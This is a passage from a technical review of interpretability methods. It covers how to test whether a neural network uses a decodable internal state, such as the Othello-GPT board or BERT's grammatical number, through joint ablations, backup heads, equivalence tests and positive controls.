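An exact calculation needs every possible set, so in practice researchers sample sets. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets and compare the average effect of subsets that include a component with that of subsets that don't. They use this comparison to put an upper limit on the effects their gradient method may have missed, and they treat interactions as a source of bias. That bias is useful for finding redundancy. If each component of network D is in the subset with probability p, the comparison gives 3p for a, although ablating a alone gives 0.

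Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) combined such averaging with freezing in *Slaying the Hydra*, removing sampled sets of heads while holding some later heads at their normal values. When they removed GPT-2 Small's name movers and backups as separate groups without freezing, the backups seemed more important, with an effect of 0.74 against 0.14. With later heads frozen, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 against 0.60.

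Sampling is too slow for large models, so they also trained a program to find the sets of heads whose removal does the most damage. Training starts with large sets and gradually moves to smaller ones, which worked better on all three models than training on single heads throughout. But across 15 combinations of model and task, the standard version scored only 0.65 on damage to the task, compared with 0.64 for ablating heads one at a time. Freezing later heads lowered the scores on two of the models and gave mixed results on the third. On ordinary language tasks, accounting for interactions seems to change the overall ranking of heads only slightly, although it can matter a great deal for particular heads.

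### When joint removal breaks something else

Removing many components carries the same risk as deleting many directions. A researcher who keeps removing components will eventually make the predictions fail, whether or not any of those components was a backup.

The damage from removing a set of heads is a poor guide to whether they are backups. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, removing the name movers and the known backups left GPT-2 Small preferring the right name in 71% of sentences. When they removed eight heads from the gradient ranking instead of the known backups, this fell to 18%, though none of the eight was a known backup. They judged the methods by comparing the network's full predictions after each removal with its predictions after removing the known backups. Removing the heads from conditional co-ablation gave a much closer match than removing those from the gradient ranking.

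Another check is how much the removal changes the model's predictions on unrelated text. Removing the name movers with the known backups changed these predictions by 0.09, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. The change was 0.14 when the name movers were removed with the heads found by conditional co-ablation, and 0.47 with those found by the gradient method. *Slaying the Hydra* uses other tasks for the same purpose, subtracting the average damage to them from the damage to the target task. In a Qwen model, removing the components picked by one gradient ranking damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the target for three of the five tasks tested. The same ranking was among the best for four of the five before the damage to other tasks was subtracted.

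Good controls therefore include removing each part alone, removing random sets of the same size, and removing wrong sets that do similar damage. Removing the three name movers lowers performance by 0.28 logits, removing the eight known backups lowers it by 0.30, and removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30, so the interaction between the groups is 0.72. Random sets of the same size showed roughly no interaction.

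Removing more components does not always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the margin by 4.75 logits when they corrupted the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, but by only 3.68 when they corrupted all 144 heads. With the circuit corrupted, the other heads pushed towards the wrong name, so corrupting them as well restored 1.08 logits of the margin. Part of the damage from a joint ablation can come from components that were not ablated.

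### From heads to a board state

Gong and colleagues tested their method on attention heads and showed that it can also run on groups of MLP neurons. They did not test it on directions that encode a world state, such as the state of a board, though the method requires only something that can be removed.

For Othello-GPT, the primary set could be the part of the residual stream that separates "mine" from "yours" for one square, at the last position after layer 4. The candidates would be what each later component writes along that square's direction. Four later layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, give 36 candidates, or 74 evaluations per square. Removing only this part of a component's output leaves the rest intact. The deletion should again move the value to the midpoint between "mine" and "yours".

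The effect should be measured on the logits of moves whose legality depends on who owns the square. A single disc affects few of the 60 possible moves, so an average over all of them could hide the change.

Conditional co-ablation can fail if there are several backups. If two heads can each restore the square from boards at earlier positions, removing either one leaves the other, and neither gains in importance. It is safer to start by removing the primary set and all 36 candidates together. If the logits still don't change, none of the candidates was compensating along that direction. If they do change, the researcher can remove each half of the candidates separately, with the primary set still missing. If removing either half alone doesn't change the logits, each half can compensate for the loss of the other.

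As a cross-check, the researcher can use denoising, which starts from the run with the primary set and all candidates removed and restores one of them at a time. If several can each bring the logits back, they form an OR gate. The removal must block what each component writes, because wiping the direction from the residual stream after every layer would also delete the restored copy.

The same controls apply here too. Deleting the representation of a different square's owner, with the square chosen so that the deletion damages predictions about as much, would show whether the same components respond to any disturbance. Moves elsewhere on the board that don't depend on the deleted square can replace unrelated text. If their logits change as much as those of moves that do depend on it, the joint removal has damaged more than that square's state.

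## Showing that a decodable state is unused

The evidence that a state is unused is stronger if ablating it still changes nothing after a researcher has confirmed the removal with a new probe, frozen the components that might compensate, repeated the deletion in every later layer and removed the likely backups. Each of these tests rules out a different way for an effect to stay hidden. A null result is especially persuasive when the removal is drastic, because deleting too much usually damages the predictions. Such damage can make an unused state look important, but excessive deletion rarely hides the effect of removing a state the network uses.

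A null result is good evidence that the network doesn't use the state only if the measurements could have detected an effect. The researcher therefore needs to estimate the largest effect consistent with the data, and to run a positive control by applying the same procedure to something the network does use.

### An upper limit on the effect

An experiment may fail to find a statistically significant effect only because it was too small, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains. To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers first have to choose a range of effects that are too small to matter. An equivalence test then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely within that range.

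For example, suppose someone deletes the owner of a square from Othello-GPT's activations and measures how far the logit of a move that depends on that square falls. They use one position from each of 400 games. The average fall is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.5:

standard error = 0.5/√400 = 0.025

90% interval = 0.02 ± 1.645 · 0.025 = −0.021 to 0.061

The data rule out an average fall of more than 0.061 at the 5% level. If the researcher had decided in advance that falls below 0.1 don't matter, this would show that the effect is negligible. If they had set no such threshold, the result would be what *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls an exclusion bound, which rules out larger effects but doesn't show that smaller ones are unimportant.

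The same paper puts the smallest effect that an experiment would detect 80% of the time at 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.07 here. Correlated data increase both this number and the upper limit. If the 400 positions came from only 40 games, and positions from the same game gave nearly identical results, the standard error would be 0.5/√40 ≈ 0.079 and the upper limit would rise to 0.15. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) drops one of its bounds because its 195 measurements came from only 75 prompts.

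*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter would be statistically significant. It therefore reports the tightest limit on the effect's size that the data support.

A limit on the average effect does little to rule out large effects in rare cases. If the deletion never changes the top-ranked move in 400 games, the true rate of changes could still be as high as 0.75%, since 0.9925⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

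The limit also applies only to the total effect, which includes any response from later layers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) argues that an important component usually remains visible despite its backups, because they restore only about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a measured fall of at most 0.061 could mean a fall of up to 0.061/0.3 ≈ 0.20 without repair. But complete repair could hide a loss of any size, so the researcher has to measure the limit again with the suspected backups frozen.

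### Checking that the test can find an effect

Othello-GPT already has a suitable positive control. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh and colleagues zeroed the neurons that detect one of the patterns that make a given move legal, such as a particular diagonal. The move's logit fell by 1.61 on average when that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.72 when a different pattern did.

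Despite this, the usual score fell by only 0.6 percentage points. In one example, the logit of a legal move fell from 8.56 to 2.60, but the logits of illegal moves were about 2.26, so the prediction still counted as correct. A researcher who deletes the board representation and sees no change in this score has therefore ruled out very little. Showing that the logit changed by at most 0.061 would be much stronger evidence, since that is about 4% of the effect of those neurons.

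A null result is stronger evidence that a feature is unused when the test more often detects features that are used. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test that removes a feature from a Pythia model and checks whether this harms predictions of the associated word more than other predictions. Of the features most strongly associated with a word, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The features that failed may have no specific effect on their word, or the test may have missed the effect, so the paper also uses positive controls to check how sensitive the test is.

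Suppose a researcher initially thinks a state is equally likely to be used or unused, and the test for use never gives a false positive. If the test detects 95% of used states, a null result lowers the probability of use from 50% to 5%. If it detects only 10%, a null result lowers the probability to 47%.

The positive control should also act in the same place as the ablation it is meant to support. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested a model of gene activity in which some attention heads seemed to track which genes regulate others. Neither zeroing the top five heads nor making their attention uniform changed the model's score. Ablating the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 left the score at exactly 0.704, while ablating the MLP in layer 8 lowered it by 0.005. The layer 8 result shows that the score can change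 under ablation, but not that it is sensitive to changes in layers 13 to 15. Since the score stayed exactly the same when the MLPs in those layers were ablated, it may not depend on those layers at all.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found null results for states that reversed when the state was removed more thoroughly. One such state is whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. In a pretrained Mamba model (an alternative to the transformer) that Jiang fine-tuned to track this, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. But the activations varied no more along that direction than along a random one. When Jiang instead removed the state with INLP, the model lost almost all of its accuracy. In the two pretrained models that Jiang highlights, removal with INLP reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with under 3% for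 removing random subspaces of the same size.

Jiang also warns that the probe and the ablation may act on different activations without the researcher noticing. A Mamba block returns its output separately from the running sum, so someone who records only the sum gets activations from one block too early. These differ from the correct ones by 31% in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

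Similar doubts apply to *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies a recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes can decode many variables of these tasks, but deleting the probes' directions often had about as little effect as deleting random ones. The information may have survived in other directions, or the network may have recomputed it at a later step. The measured effect of an ablation also depended on the score, since ablating one of the network's two internal states at every step hardly changed its accuracy per token but lowered the rate of valid maze paths by 32.5%.

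*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) gives similar requirements for single heads. Researchers should check what the ablation code actually removes, use a continuous score that isn't saturated, and compare the result with matched controls on data they didn't use to select the head.

### Which encoding of number BERT relies on

An older study of BERT gives a good example of a state that is readable but no longer used. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies", where BERT has to prefer "goes" to "go". They used INLP to delete grammatical number at one layer, either from the subject noun or from the masked position of the verb. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

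| Layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number deleted at the noun | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number deleted at the masked verb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 |

Deleting random directions in these layers lowered performance by at most 1 point. From layer 9 onwards, deleting the noun's number has no effect, although a probe can still read it almost perfectly. This null result is convincing because the same deletion greatly reduces performance at the same position in earlier layers, and at the verb in later layers. By layer 9, BERT has evidently moved the number to the position where it uses it.

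At layer 8, deleting the grammatical number at the noun lowers accuracy by 4 points and deleting it at the verb has no effect, though BERT can't solve the task without it. Either position may be enough by itself at that depth, or other words may also hold the number. Deleting it at both positions together would test the first explanation. Lasri and colleagues found some support for the second by blocking attention. Blocking attention to the noun in any single layer had almost no effect. Blocking all attention to the noun from layer 2 to layer 8 lowered accuracy by about 40 points, while blocking only the verb's attention to it lowered accuracy by about 10 at most, so most of the information travels through other words.

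BERT also encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Lasri and colleagues found that deleting directions learned from verbs did no harm at the noun, nor did deleting directions learned from nouns at the verb. A probe trained on both could read number from either, yet deleting its directions had an effect at the noun and little at the masked verb. So a probe that can read number at several positions may still miss the encoding that matters at one of them. In Othello-GPT, it would be safer to fit the deletion to activations from the position where it will be applied.

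### Does a one-layer Othello network ignore its board?

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) claim in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that deep Othello networks use their board representation and shallow ones don't. They trained networks with one to eight layers, and one or eight heads per layer, on more than 20 million random games. The smallest network, with one layer and one head, predicted legal moves 94.9% of the time, and the larger ones up to 99.9%. In the eight-layer network, a linear probe read the board with 90.8% accuracy at the first layer and 99.5% at the last. The probe's first-layer accuracy was similar in networks with one, four and eight layers.

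To test whether a network used its board, they edited it instead of deleting it:

1. Choose two legal moves at the same point in a game, and run the network on each continuation.
2. In the run with the second move, edit the activations at one layer so that the probe reads the board that would have followed the first.
3. Check whether the logits become more similar to those from the run with the first move, using cosine similarity averaged over 50 games.

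In the eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. A network with four layers and one head gave similar results. In one-layer networks, Hazineh and colleagues found no causal use of the board representation. They plot the comparison but give no number for the largest effect the one-layer test could have missed.

A one-layer network does have less opportunity for self-repair, because no attention head or MLP runs after its only layer to restore the old board or compensate for the edit. The final normalisation can't hide an effect either, because rescaling all logits equally doesn't change their cosine similarity.

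But almost no computation is left that could use the board. The probe must read activations from after the layer's attention heads, because before them the last position holds only the latest move. Probes usually read from the end of the layer, after the MLP has run. By then the MLP may have computed the legal moves from the board and added them to the residual stream, and a later edit to the board wouldn't change them.

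Edits to the last two layers of the eight-layer network gave the same null result, even though the probe is most accurate there. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network's output depends mostly on information in the middle layers, so edits to the last layers come too late. They don't conclude that the board representation is unused. The same explanation could equally account for the result in the one-layer network. The right positive control for a one-layer network is an edit after the last layer of a deep one, which also fails.

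Alternatively, the network might hold a parallel copy of the relevant information, such as a record of who played where, in directions that the edit doesn't change. The edit may also be faulty. Hazineh and colleagues trained an inverse of the probe to turn a board into activations, but many activation vectors produce the same reading, and the inverse may return one that the network would never produce. At 90.8% accuracy, the probe also gets about 6 of the 64 squares wrong, and the two boards may differ on no more squares than that.

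A better test would edit the board after the attention heads and before the MLP. If the predictions changed to match the edited board, the one-layer network would be using it. If they didn't, and the same edit worked in the four-layer network, the claim that the one-layer network doesn't use its board would be much stronger. The current experiment gives evidence only that the one-layer network doesn't use its board after the layer has finished.

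### Do later weights read the direction?

Researchers can also check the weights for later components that could respond to a state. If d is the difference between the mean activations for "mine" and "yours", and w is the vector of a neuron's input weights, then w · d is how much the neuron's input changes between the two, before normalisation. The same calculation works for the matrices through which attention heads read the residual stream, and for the unembedding. If every result were exactly zero, deleting d could change the output only through the normalisation.

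In a one-layer network, only the unembedding remains after the layer. Multiplying the unembedding by the direction for each square would show how strongly the board representation at that point affects each move's logit, without an edit.

In a related check on Othello-GPT, Singh and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each neuron's input weights and the probe directions for mine, theirs, empty, flipped and just played, and kept the values more than two standard deviations from the mean. This is a sensible way to find the neurons most likely to use a square's state, but it can't show that none do, because about 5% of normally distributed similarities would pass whatever the neurons did. A better baseline is the cosine similarity between random vectors, which in 512 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√512 ≈ 0.044.

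Weak alignment suggests that a component doesn't read the state but doesn't prove it, partly because the probe's direction may be the wrong one to compare with. In the earlier example with two noisy coordinates, the best probe points along (4, 1). A neuron with weights (1, −4) is perpendicular to it, but the neuron's input still averages −3s, so it receives the state. Comparing the weights with the difference in means, (1, 1), would show this.

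Small effects can also add up to a large one, as when 100 neurons that respond weakly each add 0.01 to the same logit, for a total of 1. A small weight can matter if the activations vary a lot along the direction, and an attention head can copy the state into another direction that later neurons read. Strong alignment doesn't prove use either, since the neuron may never activate or later components may cancel its output. The weights are therefore most useful for choosing which components to freeze or ablate.

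### Searching again after removing a circuit

A joint ablation tests only the components the researcher thought to include. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) instead removed a whole circuit and searched automatically for another. They studied how four language models continue sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which suggests a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which suggests an inanimate cause.

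Punzo and colleagues used a gradient-based method to rank the connections between components. They took the smallest set that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence, deleted it from the network and searched again. The best replacement recovered 0.043% of the difference in GPT-2 Small and less in the other three models. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best replacements recovered 1.6% to 5.6%.

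They caution that this "does not rule out every possible form of distributed redundancy". A backup might need a different objective, different data or a much larger set of connections.

The second search also adds little to the earlier ablation. With the 20 connections ablated and everything else intact, the four models kept only 1.4% to 5.6% of the difference. A working backup would have prevented that loss, so the search could have found one only if other components were suppressing it. A backup might also share its input with the main circuit. The connection from the input to the first MLP was among the most important, and deleting it would disable any backup that needs it.

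The method should be more informative after an ablation that leaves the output unchanged. The network can still perform the task, so there is a working circuit for the second search to find. If that circuit works without carrying the deleted state, this is positive evidence that the network has another way to compute the answer.

### How often ablations miss redundant components

Mueller argues that ablation-based methods probably miss more components than researchers expect, and that nobody knows how many or which kinds. Measuring the false-negative rate would require networks whose redundancy is known in advance. No published benchmark appears to do this for the removal of world states.

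The nearest equivalent for attention heads is the set of eight backup name movers in GPT-2 Small. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, the ranking's AUC was only 0.603, where 0.5 is chance. That figure doesn't measure the share of backups that a researcher would miss, and it comes from a single circuit.

*InterpBench* (2024) provides transformers whose circuits are known and uses them to calculate true and false positive rates for circuit searches. These rates measure how well a search recovers a circuit's components, not how often an ablation misses a state that has a second copy.

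In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) deliberately built redundancy into a small transformer. They trained it to copy a number and dropped each of its two attention layers with probability 0.4 during training, always keeping at least one. Each layer therefore learned to copy the number on its own.

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested a method that breaks a network's weights into parts and keeps as few as it needs to reproduce the output. To find redundancy that the method had missed, they looked for parts whose removal had little effect in the full network but a clear effect when only the kept parts were running. Many parts of the two attention layers fitted this description, so the method had left out their duplicates. They don't calculate a false-negative rate from this, and they say their check works only when the full network compensates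 almost completely for the removal.

The same training method could produce a positive control for world states. A researcher could train small Othello networks while randomly dropping some of the layers that compute the board, then confirm that each network can predict legal moves using either copy of the board alone. Deleting one copy and then both, in many such networks, would show how often each test in this field misses a board that the network uses.
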